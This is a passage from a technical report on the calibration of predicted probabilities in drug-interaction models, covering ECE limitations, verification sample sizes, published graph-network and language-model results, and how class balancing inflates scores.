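Now take a model that scores 10,000 pairs, of which 100 average 0.99. Only 70 of those 100 interact. The error rate is 30 percent where the scores imply 1 percent, and a pharmacist who relied on them would be badly misled. In a bin of their own, these pairs contribute

100/10,000 × |0.70 − 0.99| = 0.0029

to the ECE. Chance variation would make even 100 perfectly calibrated pairs contribute about 0.0001, so the fault itself adds between 0.0028 and 0.0029. If the rest of the model has an ECE of 0.010, the total rises to 0.013. The Brier score is even less sensitive here, since squaring the gap gives a contribution of only 0.0008.

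Equal-count bins do not help much. With ten bins of 1,000, the 100 bad pairs share the top bin with 900 others. If those others are well calibrated, the bin's calibration gap is 0.029, a tenth of the gap for the bad pairs alone.

Some papers bin predictions by confidence in the predicted class, so a score of 0.01 counts as 99 percent confidence in "no interaction". This is a poor choice for interaction data, in which most pairs are negative, because the many easy negatives hide the false alarms. If 100 pairs score 0.99 and 30 of them are false alarms, while another 9,900 pairs score 0.01 and 99 percent of them do not interact, the model is right 98.7 percent of the time at a confidence of 99 percent, even though only 70 percent of the interactions it predicts are real.

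A clinical model shows the same pattern on real patients. *Broad external validation of a multivariable risk prediction model for gastrointestinal malignancy* reports good calibration up to a predicted risk of about 17 percent, a range covering about 92 percent of the patients. At a predicted risk of 30 percent, however, the observed risk was only around 20 percent. An average over all patients would mostly reflect the range where the model is well calibrated.

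Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja (2026) prove in *Beyond ECE* that for any dataset with at least one wrong prediction, there are confidences that keep the ECE below 1/N while making their measure of overconfidence risk arbitrarily large. This measure, the Calibrated Size Ratio, adds up 1/(1 − confidence) for every error and divides the total by the number of predictions. An error at 0.6 counts as 2.5 and an error at 0.99 as 100. Perfect calibration gives a ratio of about 1. The 100 pairs above, with 30 errors, give a ratio of 30, meaning that a calibrated model would need 30 times as many predictions to produce that many errors at 0.99.

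This puts the weight where the pharmacist needs it but makes the ratio unstable, because a single error at 0.9999 counts as 10,000. In simulations of perfectly calibrated models with many scores close to 1, the ratio had an average standard deviation of more than 10, so a high value from a small sample can easily be due to chance.

"Tail calibration" often refers to the calibration of forecasts for extreme outcomes, rather than of predictions near 0.99. *Post-Hoc Tail Calibration of Probabilistic Predictions Above an Operational Threshold* (2026), for example, concerns outcomes such as damaging winds or demand that exceeds capacity. A forecast of a 5 percent chance of a hurricane belongs to that tail, although 5 percent is not a confident prediction.

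*Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025) examines cases whose features lie far from most of the training data. Several algorithms were poorly calibrated on these cases, but averages over the whole dataset did not necessarily show it because such cases are rare. An unusual drug could present both problems, unfamiliar features and an extreme score.

### Better estimates of the average error

Statisticians have also studied the ECE itself, which is hard to estimate. A perfectly calibrated model still gets a positive binned ECE, because chance slightly shifts the observed frequency in every bin. With ten bins and 10,000 scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, this noise is about 0.01, more than three times what the 100 bad pairs add.

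*V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) avoids this upward bias by splitting the data. It fits a correction to the scores on one part and measures how much the correction helps on the other. A poor correction can only lower the estimate, so on average the estimate does not exceed the true error. To compare 17 estimators, the paper takes the scores of 176 real classifiers and generates new outcomes from known probabilities. Most estimators that used the same data for fitting and measuring overestimated the error in 69 to 98 percent of the runs, compared with 13 to 34 percent for the versions of V-ECE. Plain equal-count bins did better than their reputation suggests, and for the ordinary ECE they were statistically tied with the standard version of V-ECE.

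The method can also split the error into overconfidence and underconfidence in whichever class the model favours. This split can be misleading. The overestimating model above would show both faults, since its scores of 0.90 and 0.99 overstate the probability of an interaction, while its scores of 0.01 and 0.10 understate the probability that there is none.

Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, show that no estimator of the squared form of the ECE can be accurate for every possible dataset, however large the sample. This is because the true frequency could jump up and down between neighbouring scores in a way that no sample would reveal. Their proposed substitute, rankECE, sorts the predictions by score, multiplies each prediction's error (outcome minus score) by the next one's, and averages the products. The chance errors of two neighbours are independent,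 so they cancel on average, but a systematic gap remains because it affects both neighbours, whose scores are almost the same.

Unlike the binned version, rankECE has an expected value of zero only if the model is perfectly calibrated. But it is still an average over the whole dataset. With 10,000 predictions, the estimate is guaranteed in general to be within about 0.03 of its expected value at 95 percent confidence, whereas the 100 bad pairs would contribute less than 0.001.

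A running total of the errors is more useful for finding miscalibration among the highest scores. *Nonparametric Assessment of the Calibration of Individualized Treatment Effects* describes tests that sort the predictions by score and add up their errors, without bins or smoothing. For a calibrated model, the expected total is zero at every step. The total usually starts from the lowest score. In the example of 10,000 pairs with evenly spread scores, chance alone would then move it by about 40 before it reached the highest scores, enough to obscure a drop of 29 from the 100 bad pairs. If the total starts from the highest score instead, it is −29 after 100 pairs, and chance would typically have moved it by only about 1.

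### How many pairs to check

The most direct way to test a score of 0.99 is to check whether pairs with that score interact. Suppose a laboratory checks n of these pairs, chosen at random, and finds no errors. If the true error rate were e, the probability of this result would be (1 − e)^n. The largest error rate still plausible at 95 percent confidence is the value of e that makes this probability 5 percent.

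| Pairs checked, all correct | Upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Twenty correct predictions out of twenty are weak support for a score of 0.99, because a classifier whose predictions at that score are correct only 90 percent of the time would get the same result about one time in eight. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below 1 percent takes 299 checks with no errors, or 473 checks with one error.

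Requiring zero errors in 299 checks is stricter than requiring calibration. If a score of 0.99 is exactly right, 299 checks will produce about 3 errors on average, with only a 5 percent chance of none. To test whether 0.99 is accurate, rather than whether it is too low, researchers should report an interval for the error rate. Three errors in 299 checks give a 95 percent interval of about 0.2 to 2.9 percent. Ten errors in 1,000 checks narrow it to about 0.5 to 1.8 percent.

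Refuting a false 0.99 takes far fewer tests than confirming a true one. If 3 of the first 10 pairs turn out not to interact, that is already strong evidence against the claim, because a calibrated model would make at least 3 errors in 10 only about once in 9,000 attempts.

The usual sample-size guidance for clinical models is not designed for testing calibration near 99 percent. *A calibration hierarchy* recommends at least 100 events and 100 non-events for estimating the intercept and slope, and at least 200 of each for a flexible curve. These minimums apply to the whole curve, and a sample of 400 patients may include hardly any with a predicted risk of 99 percent. If scores of 0.99 are correctly calibrated, collecting 200 non-events among them would take about 20,000 cases.

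Significance tests can mislead in small samples too. The Hosmer–Lemeshow test, long a standard check, sorts patients into risk groups and looks for a significant difference between predicted and observed events. Van Calster and colleagues advise against it because it has little power and its p-value doesn't show the kind or size of the error. A nonsignificant result may mean only that the sample was too small to reveal a problem. Dimitriadis, Dümbgen and colleagues (2022), in *Honest calibration assessment for binary outcome predictions*, instead require evidence that the model is well calibrated. They draw a confidence band around the whole calibration curve, assuming only that the true frequency never falls as the score rises, and accept the model as good enough if the band stays close to the diagonal. The calculation with 299 pairs likewise assumes that the score is wrong until the data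 show otherwise.

All these figures assume independent checks. If warfarin is one of the drugs in all 299 pairs, the result mostly shows how well the model handles warfarin. Each check must also test for the event that the 0.99 refers to. Looking up the 299 pairs in DrugBank tests only whether the score predicts that a pair is listed there.

### Checking the top of a ranked list

Laboratories tend to test a model's highest-scoring pairs because those are the most likely to give a positive result. If the scores are calibrated, this selection introduces no bias. Calibration means that the fraction of pairs that interact at a given score matches that score, and choosing pairs by score uses no other information about them. If the top 300 pairs have an average score of 0.99, about 297 should interact, whether they were chosen from 1,000 pairs or a million.

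A trained model's scores contain estimation error, however, and the top of the list collects the pairs whose scores are too high. Imagine 3,000 pairs that each have a 90 percent chance of interacting. Training noise gives 1,000 of them a score of 0.81, 1,000 a score of 0.90 and 1,000 a score of 0.99. The average score is exactly right, but of the 1,000 pairs scored 0.99, 900 interact instead of the expected 990. The model is overconfident at 0.99 whether or not anyone checks the top scores, and an average over the whole list would miss it.

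Simulations in *A calibration hierarchy* show that estimation error alone can make a model overconfident. A logistic regression with the right form, fitted to 100 patients, had a calibration slope of 0.80 on 10,000 new patients. One of its four coefficients had the wrong sign. The same regression fitted to 10,000 patients had a slope of 1.00.

Selection creates bias when it uses more than the score. If a team runs three networks and keeps each pair's highest score, the pairs that one network scores at 0.99 and the other two score much lower will probably interact less than 99 percent of the time, even if each network is calibrated on its own. Choosing the cutoff after seeing the results has a similar effect. A laboratory that works down the list and sets the cutoff just above the first error will never find an error above it, so it has to decide before it starts how many pairs to check.

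## What has been measured in published interaction predictors

Published studies of interaction predictors usually do not report how often a model is right when it gives a score of 0.99. Only two of the 60 studies that Reza and colleagues reviewed, all published between January 2021 and March 2026, used a method for calibrating probabilities. Researchers focus far more on accuracy. DrugDAGT, for example, has a reported accuracy of 99.74 percent on drugs that also appeared in its training data. That figure does not measure how often the model is right at a score of 0.99, though a reader could confuse the two.

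Other researchers could in principle measure calibration, but only 31 of the 60 studies made their code available, and few released their trained networks. The review covers only graph-based models of drug interactions. A few teams outside the review have tested calibration, including Friesacher and colleagues with their ChEMBL data.

### Graph networks on listed and random pairs

The widest test, by KC and colleagues in 2020, covered all four kinds of pair. They trained on 70 percent of the listed pairs in each dataset, kept 20 percent for testing and drew negatives at random from the unlisted pairs. They then plotted reliability diagrams and computed Brier scores for the three networks that disagreed about tranylcypromine and melphalan: a plain graph network that uses only immediate neighbours, SkipGNN, which adds second-order neighbours, and their own HOGCN, which also adds third-order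 neighbours.

The plain network was badly calibrated on protein pairs and gene-disease pairs. Only about 20 to 30 percent of the pairs it scored near 0.8 were listed. Yet its AUC was 0.907 on the protein data and 0.906 on the gene-disease data, which most papers would present as a success.

An imaginary test with 1,000 listed and 1,000 random pairs shows how both results can hold at once:

| Score | Listed pairs | Random pairs | Share listed |
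|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 880 | 60 | 94% |
| 0.80 | 40 | 120 | 25% |
| 0.20 | 80 | 820 | 9% |

The AUC in this example is 0.92 because most listed pairs are in the top row and most random pairs are in the bottom row. The 160 pairs in the middle barely affect the ranking, although their scores are wrong by 55 points. The score of 0.97 is only 3 points too high, so a large error at 0.8 doesn't imply an equally large one near 0.99. KC and colleagues don't report the observed frequency for scores of 0.99 or how many pairs scored near 0.8.

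They describe the plain network as overconfident at every score on three of the four datasets. In this report's terms, that is overestimation. Shrinking the logits towards zero would not fix it, because that would raise the low scores, which are already too high.

HOGCN had the lowest Brier score on the drug-drug, protein and gene-disease data, and KC and colleagues conclude that it was better calibrated. That is plausible, but the Brier score also rewards discrimination, and HOGCN had the highest AUC on all three datasets, so its lower Brier scores could come partly or entirely from better ranking.

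On the drug-target data, SkipGNN was the best calibrated of the three networks, although HOGCN ranked the pairs better, with an AUC of 0.934 against 0.922. KC and colleagues suggest that information from more distant neighbours made their network, HOGCN, overconfident on this dataset. A network that seems well calibrated on drug pairs therefore still needs testing on drug-target pairs.

Tranylcypromine with melphalan was one of five unlisted pairs that the plain network scored between 0.90 and 0.93 and HOGCN scored between 0.01 and 0.35. For hydrocodone, an opioid painkiller, with melphalan, the plain network's score was 0.905 and HOGCN's was 0.012, so the predicted odds differed by a factor of nearly 800.

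These are extreme cases, because KC and colleagues picked the pairs whose scores fell most. Both networks could be well calibrated and still disagree this much. If a score of 0.905 is perfectly calibrated, about one in ten pairs with that score will not interact, and a network with more information may correctly give some of those pairs lower scores. Searching every drug pair for the largest drops would tend to find them.

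KC and colleagues treat HOGCN's low scores as correct because DrugBank does not list the five pairs. But if hydrocodone and melphalan do interact, the plain network's score for that pair was more accurate. A pharmacist who gets a score of 0.9 for a pair from one network might get a score near zero from another reasonable network trained on the same data.

### Confidence in a target or a mechanism

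Other researchers have measured confidence in a more specific answer, such as which protein a drug acts on. Ye, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Intervention for Measuring Confidence in Drug-Target Interaction Prediction*, used two biomedical knowledge graphs, Hetionet and BioKG. A knowledge graph stores facts as triplets, such as a drug, the relation "targets" and a protein. Given the drug and the relation, a model scores every candidate for the missing third item.

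These raw scores are not probabilities, so the team compared three ways of turning them into a confidence. The first applies a sigmoid to the highest score. The second rescales the top few scores so that they add up to 1. The third, the team's own method, changes one number in the drug's vector at a time, scores the candidates again and checks whether the leading ones stay in the same order. A prediction gets a high confidence if they do after most of these changes.

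The new method had the lowest ECE in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and graph. The results on BioKG also show how little a low ECE can mean:

| Model | ECE with the sigmoid | ECE with the new method | Accuracy of the most confident tenth, new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | 0.150 | 0.063 | 69% |
| ComplEx | 0.154 | 0.027 | 6% |
| DistMult | 0.026 | 0.041 | 23% |
| RotatE | 0.083 | 0.063 | 65% |
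| TransH | 0.034 | 0.027 | 59% |
| CrossE | 0.018 | 0.016 | 39% |

ComplEx's ECE fell by more than four fifths, but only 6 percent of its most confident predictions were right. A model that is nearly always wrong can get a low ECE by giving nearly all its predictions a low confidence. Across both graphs and all three measures, the highest accuracy for any model's most confident tenth of predictions was TransE's 69 percent. Any of these models would therefore have been badly overconfident if it had given its whole top tenth a confidence of 0.99.

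Ye and colleagues also recalibrated one model, RotatE, in two ways. Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to the scores, lowered the ECE substantially for the two older confidence measures and less for the new one. Isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function, brought the reliability diagrams closer to the diagonal overall. The paper doesn't describe a separate calibration set, and if the curves were fitted and evaluated on the same cases, the results would overstate the improvement.

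Riyazat and colleagues built MARD, a language model with 7 billion parameters, to predict the mechanisms of drug interactions. It assigns each pair of drugs to one of seven families of mechanisms, such as changes in metabolism or excretion, and gives a confidence. For example, it predicted with a confidence of 0.85 that the antifungal voriconazole slows the breakdown of the cancer drug axitinib.

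MARD was strongly overconfident with plain decoding, in which the model writes a single answer and picks the most likely word at each step. Its ECE was 0.228. For answers with confidence between 0.80 and 0.90, accuracy was 29 points below confidence, so an answer with a confidence of 0.85 was right about 56 percent of the time.

The team then added several corrections that need no further training of the model:

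| How MARD chooses its answer | ECE |
|---|---|
| One answer, plain decoding | 0.228 |
| Best of eight answers, as rated by a second model | 0.208 |
| Majority vote | 0.198 |
| Vote combined with the second model's ratings | 0.151 |
| The same, with doubtful answers withheld | 0.068 |

The last step produces about half of the improvement by leaving pairs out. The full system answers only 39 percent of the pairs, so its ECE of 0.068 doesn't measure calibration on the other 61 percent.

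The rule for withholding answers was also less reliable than that ECE suggests. At one setting, Riyazat and colleagues chose cutoffs on validation pairs so that 85 percent of the answers in each family would be correct. On the test pairs, the system answered 74 percent and got the family right in 63.5 percent of those, an error rate of 36.5 percent instead of the intended 15 percent.

The test pairs were also split evenly among the seven families, whereas in DrugBank the largest family has 47 times as many pairs as the smallest. MARD's accuracy before the corrections ranged from 26 percent for interactions that affect a drug's distribution in the body to 77 percent for those that raise the risk of side effects. Its ECE on a natural mixture of pairs could therefore be quite different. In the system's favour, its ECE on unseen drugs and pairs stayed within 0.02 of the value on seen ones.

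Every pair in these tests came from DrugBank's list of interactions. MARD can decline to answer, but "no interaction" is not one of its seven families, so its confidence in a mechanism is conditional on the two drugs interacting. The tests therefore measured only how well MARD identifies the mechanism when two drugs do interact. If drugs A and B have a 10 percent chance of interacting, and MARD is correctly 99 percent sure of the mechanism if they do, the chance that they interact by that mechanism is 0.10 × 0.99, or 9.9 percent.

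### Searching the literature for top predictions

Many papers offer a different kind of evidence by looking up a model's highest-scoring unlisted pairs in other sources. Feng, Zhang and Shi (2020), in *DPDDI*, trained a graph network on 1,562 drugs with 180,576 listed interactions. They ranked the other 1,038,565 pairs and searched for the top 20 in DrugBank and Drugs.com. They report confirming 13, ten in DrugBank and three on Drugs.com.

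One pair, doxycycline with bleomycin, appears twice in their table, with the drugs in opposite order. The list therefore contains 19 different pairs, of which 12 (63 percent) were confirmed. The 95 percent interval would run from about 38 to 84 percent if the pairs were independent, but they are far from independent, because 13 of them involve either the antibiotic doxycycline or the Parkinson's drug pramipexole.

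The check suggests that the ranking is useful. Listed pairs made up 14.8 percent of the pairs in this dataset, compared with 31 percent among the 1,900 drugs in DrugBank's 2025 release. If the share rose by the same amount for Feng's drugs, a search of the newer release would confirm about 19 percent of randomly chosen unlisted pairs, or three or four of 19. The check confirmed 12, which is clearly better, although pairs of heavily studied drugs would be easier to confirm than random pairs.

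The check cannot show whether the model is calibrated, because Feng and colleagues give the rank of each pair but not its score, so there is no predicted probability to compare with the 63 percent. The 63 percent is also not a good estimate of how many of the pairs interact. If reference works list about 60 percent of real interactions, as the comparison with the British National Formulary suggested, then 19 real interactions would produce about 11 confirmations. Twelve confirmations are therefore compatible with all 19 pairs being real, but also with seven false alarms, or more if some of the DrugBank entries are wrong.

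The sources counted as confirmation vary in strength. According to DrugBank, doxycycline may reduce the excretion of bleomycin, and its entry for ibuprofen and abacavir uses the same cautious wording. KC and colleagues cite publications for five drug pairs that HOGCN scored higher than the other networks. They cite an article on a probable interaction between dapsone and warfarin, a pair scored at 0.885. For levofloxacin with tobramycin, scored at 0.823, they cite a study of two antibiotics "alone or in combination with cefepime", a third antibiotic. Judging by its title, the study may never have combined the first two with each other.

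The same team ran a larger check on 17,893 gene-disease associations that were missing from the training data but recorded in DisGeNET, a database of such links. HOGCN scored 97 percent of them higher than the plain network did. The weakness this time was that the check included only recorded associations, so a model that simply raised all its scores would have done equally well. A calibration test also needs to include pairs that turn out not to interact, chosen without regard to the result.

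The top-20 check would be much more informative if the researchers published the scores, drew pairs at random from several score ranges, and had people who could not see the scores investigate each pair. If a search found no evidence of an interaction, the pair would count as unresolved until an experiment had tested it.

### Confidence stated by general language models

A pharmacist can also ask a general-purpose language model whether drugs A and B interact, and request a confidence percentage. An answer of "99 percent" would be generated as text rather than computed by a sigmoid trained on labelled pairs. Some models may still have learned to give sensible percentages, so these need testing like any other score.

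Tests on drug pairs have mostly measured accuracy. *Drug-drug interaction identification using large language models* reports accuracies of 61 percent for GPT-4o-mini, 60 percent for LLaMA3-70B and 50 percent for MedGemma-27B in deciding whether two drugs interact. Precision was between 52 and 66 percent, so at least a third of the interactions the models reported were false alarms. GPT-4o-mini reached 87 percent when it had to find the one interaction among three drugs. As with MARD, performance on a question that guarantees an interaction is weak evidence of how well a model judges a pair that may not interact.

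Researchers have studied stated confidence more on medical exam questions. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) gave each of six models 2,000 multiple-choice questions, 100 from each of 20 specialties. After each answer, they asked the model to rate its certainty from 0 to 100.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
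| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |

The smallest of these errors are partly due to chance. The team calculated the ECE separately for each specialty and then averaged the results. With 100 questions and an accuracy of 90 percent, even a perfectly calibrated model would typically have an ECE of at least 0.02. The differences between subjects were larger. Averaged over the six models, the ECE was 0.041 for questions about skin and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were systematically overconfident. A good average on medical questions is therefore weak evidence about drug interactions, where the ECE could be at either end of that range.

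Older and smaller models did much worse. *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 655 licensing-exam questions, each in three wordings. Average confidence was 76.1 percent for correct answers and 74.4 percent for wrong ones. Qwen2-7B was right 46 percent of the time with an average confidence of about 76 percent, and its confidence was slightly higher for wrong answers than for correct ones.

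Five of the 12 models had an average confidence below their accuracy, including GPT-4o, which had an average confidence of 63 percent and an accuracy of 74 percent. The wording of the request may explain some of this, because Omar and colleagues asked for a percentage on each of the four options, adding up to 100. In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, which used 2,487 questions from US medical exams, every model tended towards overconfidence, including GPT-4o. Correcting a model's stated confidence would require choosing one wording first and measuring the error with that wording.

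Some of the most alarming figures in this literature answer a different question from the pharmacist's. *Performance of the Large Language Models*, a test on 237 questions from the Chinese nursing exam, reports that four models gave between 88 and 94 percent of their wrong answers with high confidence, meaning a rating of 8 or more. The pharmacist needs the reverse, the share of high-confidence answers that are right. The paper's counts make it possible to work this out:

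| Model | All answers correct | High-confidence answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Sider Fusion | 64% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 70% | 71% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 85% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 86% | 87% |

High confidence raised the chance of a correct answer by only one or two points, because the models gave nearly every answer with high confidence. Such a rating is almost useless for deciding which answers to check. *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, a study of radiology explanations written for patients, similarly found that the correlation between stated certainty and accuracy never exceeded 0.124, and that the models presented 88 percent of their worst errors with high confidence.

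Researchers have tried alternatives to the confidence a model states. One is the probability the model assigns internally to its chosen answer. In the study of US exam questions, this gave every model a better Brier score than its stated confidence did, but the gain was small for GPT-4o, from 0.10 to 0.09, and small models remained poorly calibrated. Another is how often the model's answers agree when it is asked the same question several times. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* applied this to clinical problems on which even the best models, including o1 and DeepSeek-R1, had low accuracy. The models were still overconfident, since a model can repeat the same mistake every time.

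Underconfidence can also lead reviewers to check more answers than necessary. In *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026), a language model worked out from patients' records which courses of treatment they had received, and reviewers checked its answers. Its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.278 and implied more errors than there were. Reviewers who used it to estimate when fewer than 5 percent of the remaining answers were wrong would have stopped after checking 84 percent of the patients, although the true error rate had fallen below 5 percent after about 63 percent.

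## How artificial class balance inflates probabilities

A model that learns perfectly from equal numbers of listed and random pairs gives probabilities that are correct when half of all pairs interact. Usually, a far smaller share of the possible pairs in a set of drugs or proteins interact. The model's scores therefore overestimate the chance that an ordinary pair interacts, and the error grows as interactions become rarer.

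Artificial class balance causes prior shift, a difference in prevalence between training and use. Unlike most causes of miscalibration, prior shift can be corrected with simple arithmetic if the true prevalence of interactions is known.

### Correcting the odds

Bayes' rule splits the odds that a pair interacts into two factors. With x for the features of the pair,

odds of interacting given x = prevalence odds × P(x given interacting) / P(x given not interacting)

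The prevalence odds are π/(1 − π), where π is the prevalence. The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more common such features are among interacting pairs than among the rest. Throwing away non-interacting pairs at random does not change this ratio, because the pairs that remain have the same mix of features. Only the prevalence odds change. Dividing the equation for the pairs of interest by the equation for the training set therefore cancels the likelihood ratio and leaves

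true odds = score odds × (prevalence odds in use / prevalence odds in training)

Liu, who uses an equivalent version, credits it to Elkan in 2001 and to Saerens and colleagues in 2002.

With one negative for every positive, the prevalence odds in training are 1, so the score odds equal the likelihood ratio. A score of 0.99 for drugs A and B means features like theirs are 99 times as common among interacting pairs as among other pairs. That is strong evidence, but it may not make an interaction likely.

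| Prevalence in use | True probability at a score of 0.99 | Score needed for a true 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 10% | 0.92 | 0.9989 |
| 1% | 0.50 | 0.9999 |
| 0.1% | 0.09 | 0.99999 |

Counting gives the same answer at a prevalence of 1 percent. Of 10,000 pairs, 100 interact. If 99 of those 100 score 0.99, the likelihood ratio of 99 means that 1 percent of the other 9,900 pairs, or 99 pairs, also score 0.99, so half of the 198 pairs with that score interact.

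The correction subtracts the same constant from every pair's logit, so the ranking and the AUC stay the same. At a prevalence of 1 percent, the constant is ln 99, or about 4.6. A predicted probability of 0.99 also has a logit of ln 99, so its corrected logit is 0 and its corrected probability is 0.5.

### What 0.99 means in real interaction networks

In the datasets that KC and colleagues used, the share of all possible pairs that are listed gives a first estimate of prevalence. The table shows the correction for a model trained on equal numbers of listed and random pairs.

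| Kind of pair | Listed share | Corrected probability for a score of 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Drug–drug | 4.2% | 0.81 |
| Protein–protein | 0.15% | 0.13 |
| Drug–target | 0.13% | 0.11 |
| Gene–disease | 0.08% | 0.08 |

The listed shares underestimate prevalence because the databases are incomplete, so the corrected probabilities are too low as well. If the true number of interacting protein pairs were ten times the number listed, and all the negatives in training were genuine, a score of 0.99 would mean a probability of 0.60 instead of 0.13, still well below 0.99. Any undetected interactions among the training negatives would raise the probability further.

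For drug pairs, the choice of drugs affects the prevalence as much as gaps in the list do. A predicted probability of 0.99 falls to 0.98 after correction with the 31 percent prevalence among 1,900 drugs in DrugBank, but to 0.42 with the 0.7 percent prevalence among 19,853 drugs. A pharmacist checking two drugs needs the prevalence among pairs that come up in practice, which neither DrugBank figure measures.

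One way to estimate the prevalence is to investigate a random sample of the relevant pairs. Suppose 3 of 299 interact. The 95 percent interval for the prevalence runs from about 0.2 to 2.9 percent, so the corrected probability for a score of 0.99 could be anywhere between 0.17 and 0.75.

Testing a model on a balanced set of pairs hides the problem, because the test set has the same class balance as the training data. It can also make a bad result look less severe. For example, about a quarter of the protein pairs that KC's plain graph network scored near 0.8 were listed. If the test set contained one random pair for each listed one, then among all possible protein pairs, only about 1 in 2,000 of those scored near 0.8 would be listed.

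### Imbalance alone does not raise the scores

Cross-entropy works as well for a true probability of 0.001 as for one of 0.5, so a model trained on data with the natural prevalence simply gives most cases low scores. Researchers often rebalance their data anyway, because they regard imbalance itself as the problem. If 1 percent of patients have a disease, for example, a classifier that labels everyone healthy is 99 percent accurate but detects no cases.

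Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, tested this with logistic regression on simulated patients. They varied the share of events (1, 10 or 30 percent), the number of predictors and the size of the training set, and ran each of the 24 combinations 2,000 times. Each time they trained on the original data and on three versions balanced by different methods. Undersampling discards random cases from the larger class, oversampling duplicates cases from the smaller class, and SMOTE (synthetic minority oversampling technique) creates artificial cases at random points on the line between a real case and one of its nearest neighbours in the same class.

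Models trained on the original data had median calibration intercepts between −0.05 and 0.03, where 0 is ideal. After balancing, the medians were −4.5 or lower when events made up 1 percent of the original data, −2.1 or lower at 10 percent and −0.7 or lower at 30 percent. The prior-shift formula gives −4.60, −2.20 and −0.85, so it accounts for nearly all of the error. An intercept of −4.6 means the predicted odds are 99 times too high.

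Balancing did not improve the ranking. Models trained on the original data always had a median AUC at least as high as that of models trained on balanced data, and undersampling often reduced the AUC, especially when events were rare and the training set was small.

Models trained on balanced data identified more of the patients with the event, but only because the cutoff stayed at 0.5. When 1 percent of patients have the event, hardly any patient has a risk above 50 percent, so the uncorrected models had a median sensitivity of zero at that cutoff. Balancing multiplies the odds by 99, which moves many patients above the cutoff. Lowering the uncorrected model's cutoff to 1 percent has the same effect and keeps the probabilities correct.

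Van den Goorbergh and colleagues found the same trade-off in data on 3,369 premenopausal women with ovarian tumours, of which 20 percent were malignant. At a cutoff of 0.5, logistic regression on the original data correctly classified 31 percent of the malignant tumours and 96 percent of the benign ones. Either balancing the data or moving the cutoff to 0.192 brought both figures to between 69 and 78 percent. The AUC was 0.79 or 0.80 in every case. But balancing lowered the calibration intercept from about 0.06 to between −1.32 and −1.50, compared with the −1.44 given by the formula.

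### Flexible models

Interaction predictors are more complex than logistic regression. *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models* (Carriero, Luijken and colleagues, 2024) extended the simulations to six algorithms, including support vector machines, random forests and XGBoost, which builds many small decision trees in sequence. Two of the six, RUSBoost and EasyEnsemble, undersample internally. Across 18 scenarios, models without any correction for imbalance were always at least as well calibrated as models with one. With 20 percent events, RUSBoost and EasyEnsemble had median intercepts of −1.27 and −1.3 even without prior balancing of the data, close to the −1.39 that the formula implies.

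Random forests were the one exception in the simulations, where they often remained well calibrated after training on oversampled data. But when Carriero and colleagues predicted deaths within 90 days among 34,098 intensive-care patients, the oversampled forest overestimated the risk, as did every other corrected model.

Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) provide the largest set of real examples in *Tipping the Balance*. They retrained models on ten clinical datasets with 605,842 patients in all, changing only the class balance of the training data. On average, the AUC fell by 0.002 to 0.01 and the Brier score rose by 0.029 to 0.080. Their results can also be used to check the formula, by comparing the intercept it implies with the one they measured.

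| Outcome and model | Share with the outcome | Implied intercept | Under-sampling | Over-sampling | SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary disease, logistic regression | 11.1% | −2.08 | −2.12 | −2.08 | −2.05 |
| Self-reported diabetes, neural network | 13.9% | −1.82 | −1.83 | −1.71 | −1.47 |
| Surviving sepsis, gradient boosting | 92.6% | +2.53 | +2.54 | +2.53 | +2.54 |
| Undiagnosed diabetes, XGBoost | 4.0% | −3.18 | −3.42 | −3.27 | −1.81 |
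| Death in intensive care within 48 hours, gradient boosting | 4.6% | −3.03 | −3.16 | −0.91 | −0.36 |

Balancing the classes pulls the average prediction towards one half, which raises it for rare outcomes and lowers it for common ones. The outcome in the sepsis data is survival, which is common, unlike the outcomes in the other datasets. The models trained on balanced sepsis data therefore greatly underestimated patients' chances of survival.

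Undersampling produced almost exactly the implied error in four of these five models and slightly more in the fifth. This result is relevant to predicting drug–protein interactions because negative sampling is a form of undersampling in which researchers keep all the listed pairs and a random fraction of the unlisted ones. The neural network is also the model most similar to the networks that predict interactions, and its intercept of −1.83 suggests that the whole shift appears in such networks' predictions.

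Some of Andersen's results don't fit this pattern. For cardiovascular deaths, the model trained on the original data already had an intercept of −3.30, about what balanced training would produce, and the paper doesn't explain why. For glucose readings in intensive care, a random forest was badly calibrated with or without balancing.

Oversampling and SMOTE had much less effect on some of the tree-based models, probably because such models can isolate small groups of cases. When oversampling duplicates a patient, all the copies lie at the same point. A smooth model such as logistic regression fits them by raising its predictions over a whole region, but a tree can put them in a small leaf and leave its other predictions nearly unchanged. The tree then avoids prior shift by partly memorising its training cases, which can harm calibration in other ways.

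Chouit, Rachdi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable machine learning for chronic kidney disease prediction*, report how much SMOTE changed the ECE of six models. Among 491 hospital patients, 56 of whom developed kidney disease, the results for three of them were:

| Model | ECE without SMOTE | ECE with SMOTE |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.018 | 0.179 |
| XGBoost | 0.030 | 0.129 |
| LightGBM | 0.063 | 0.083 |

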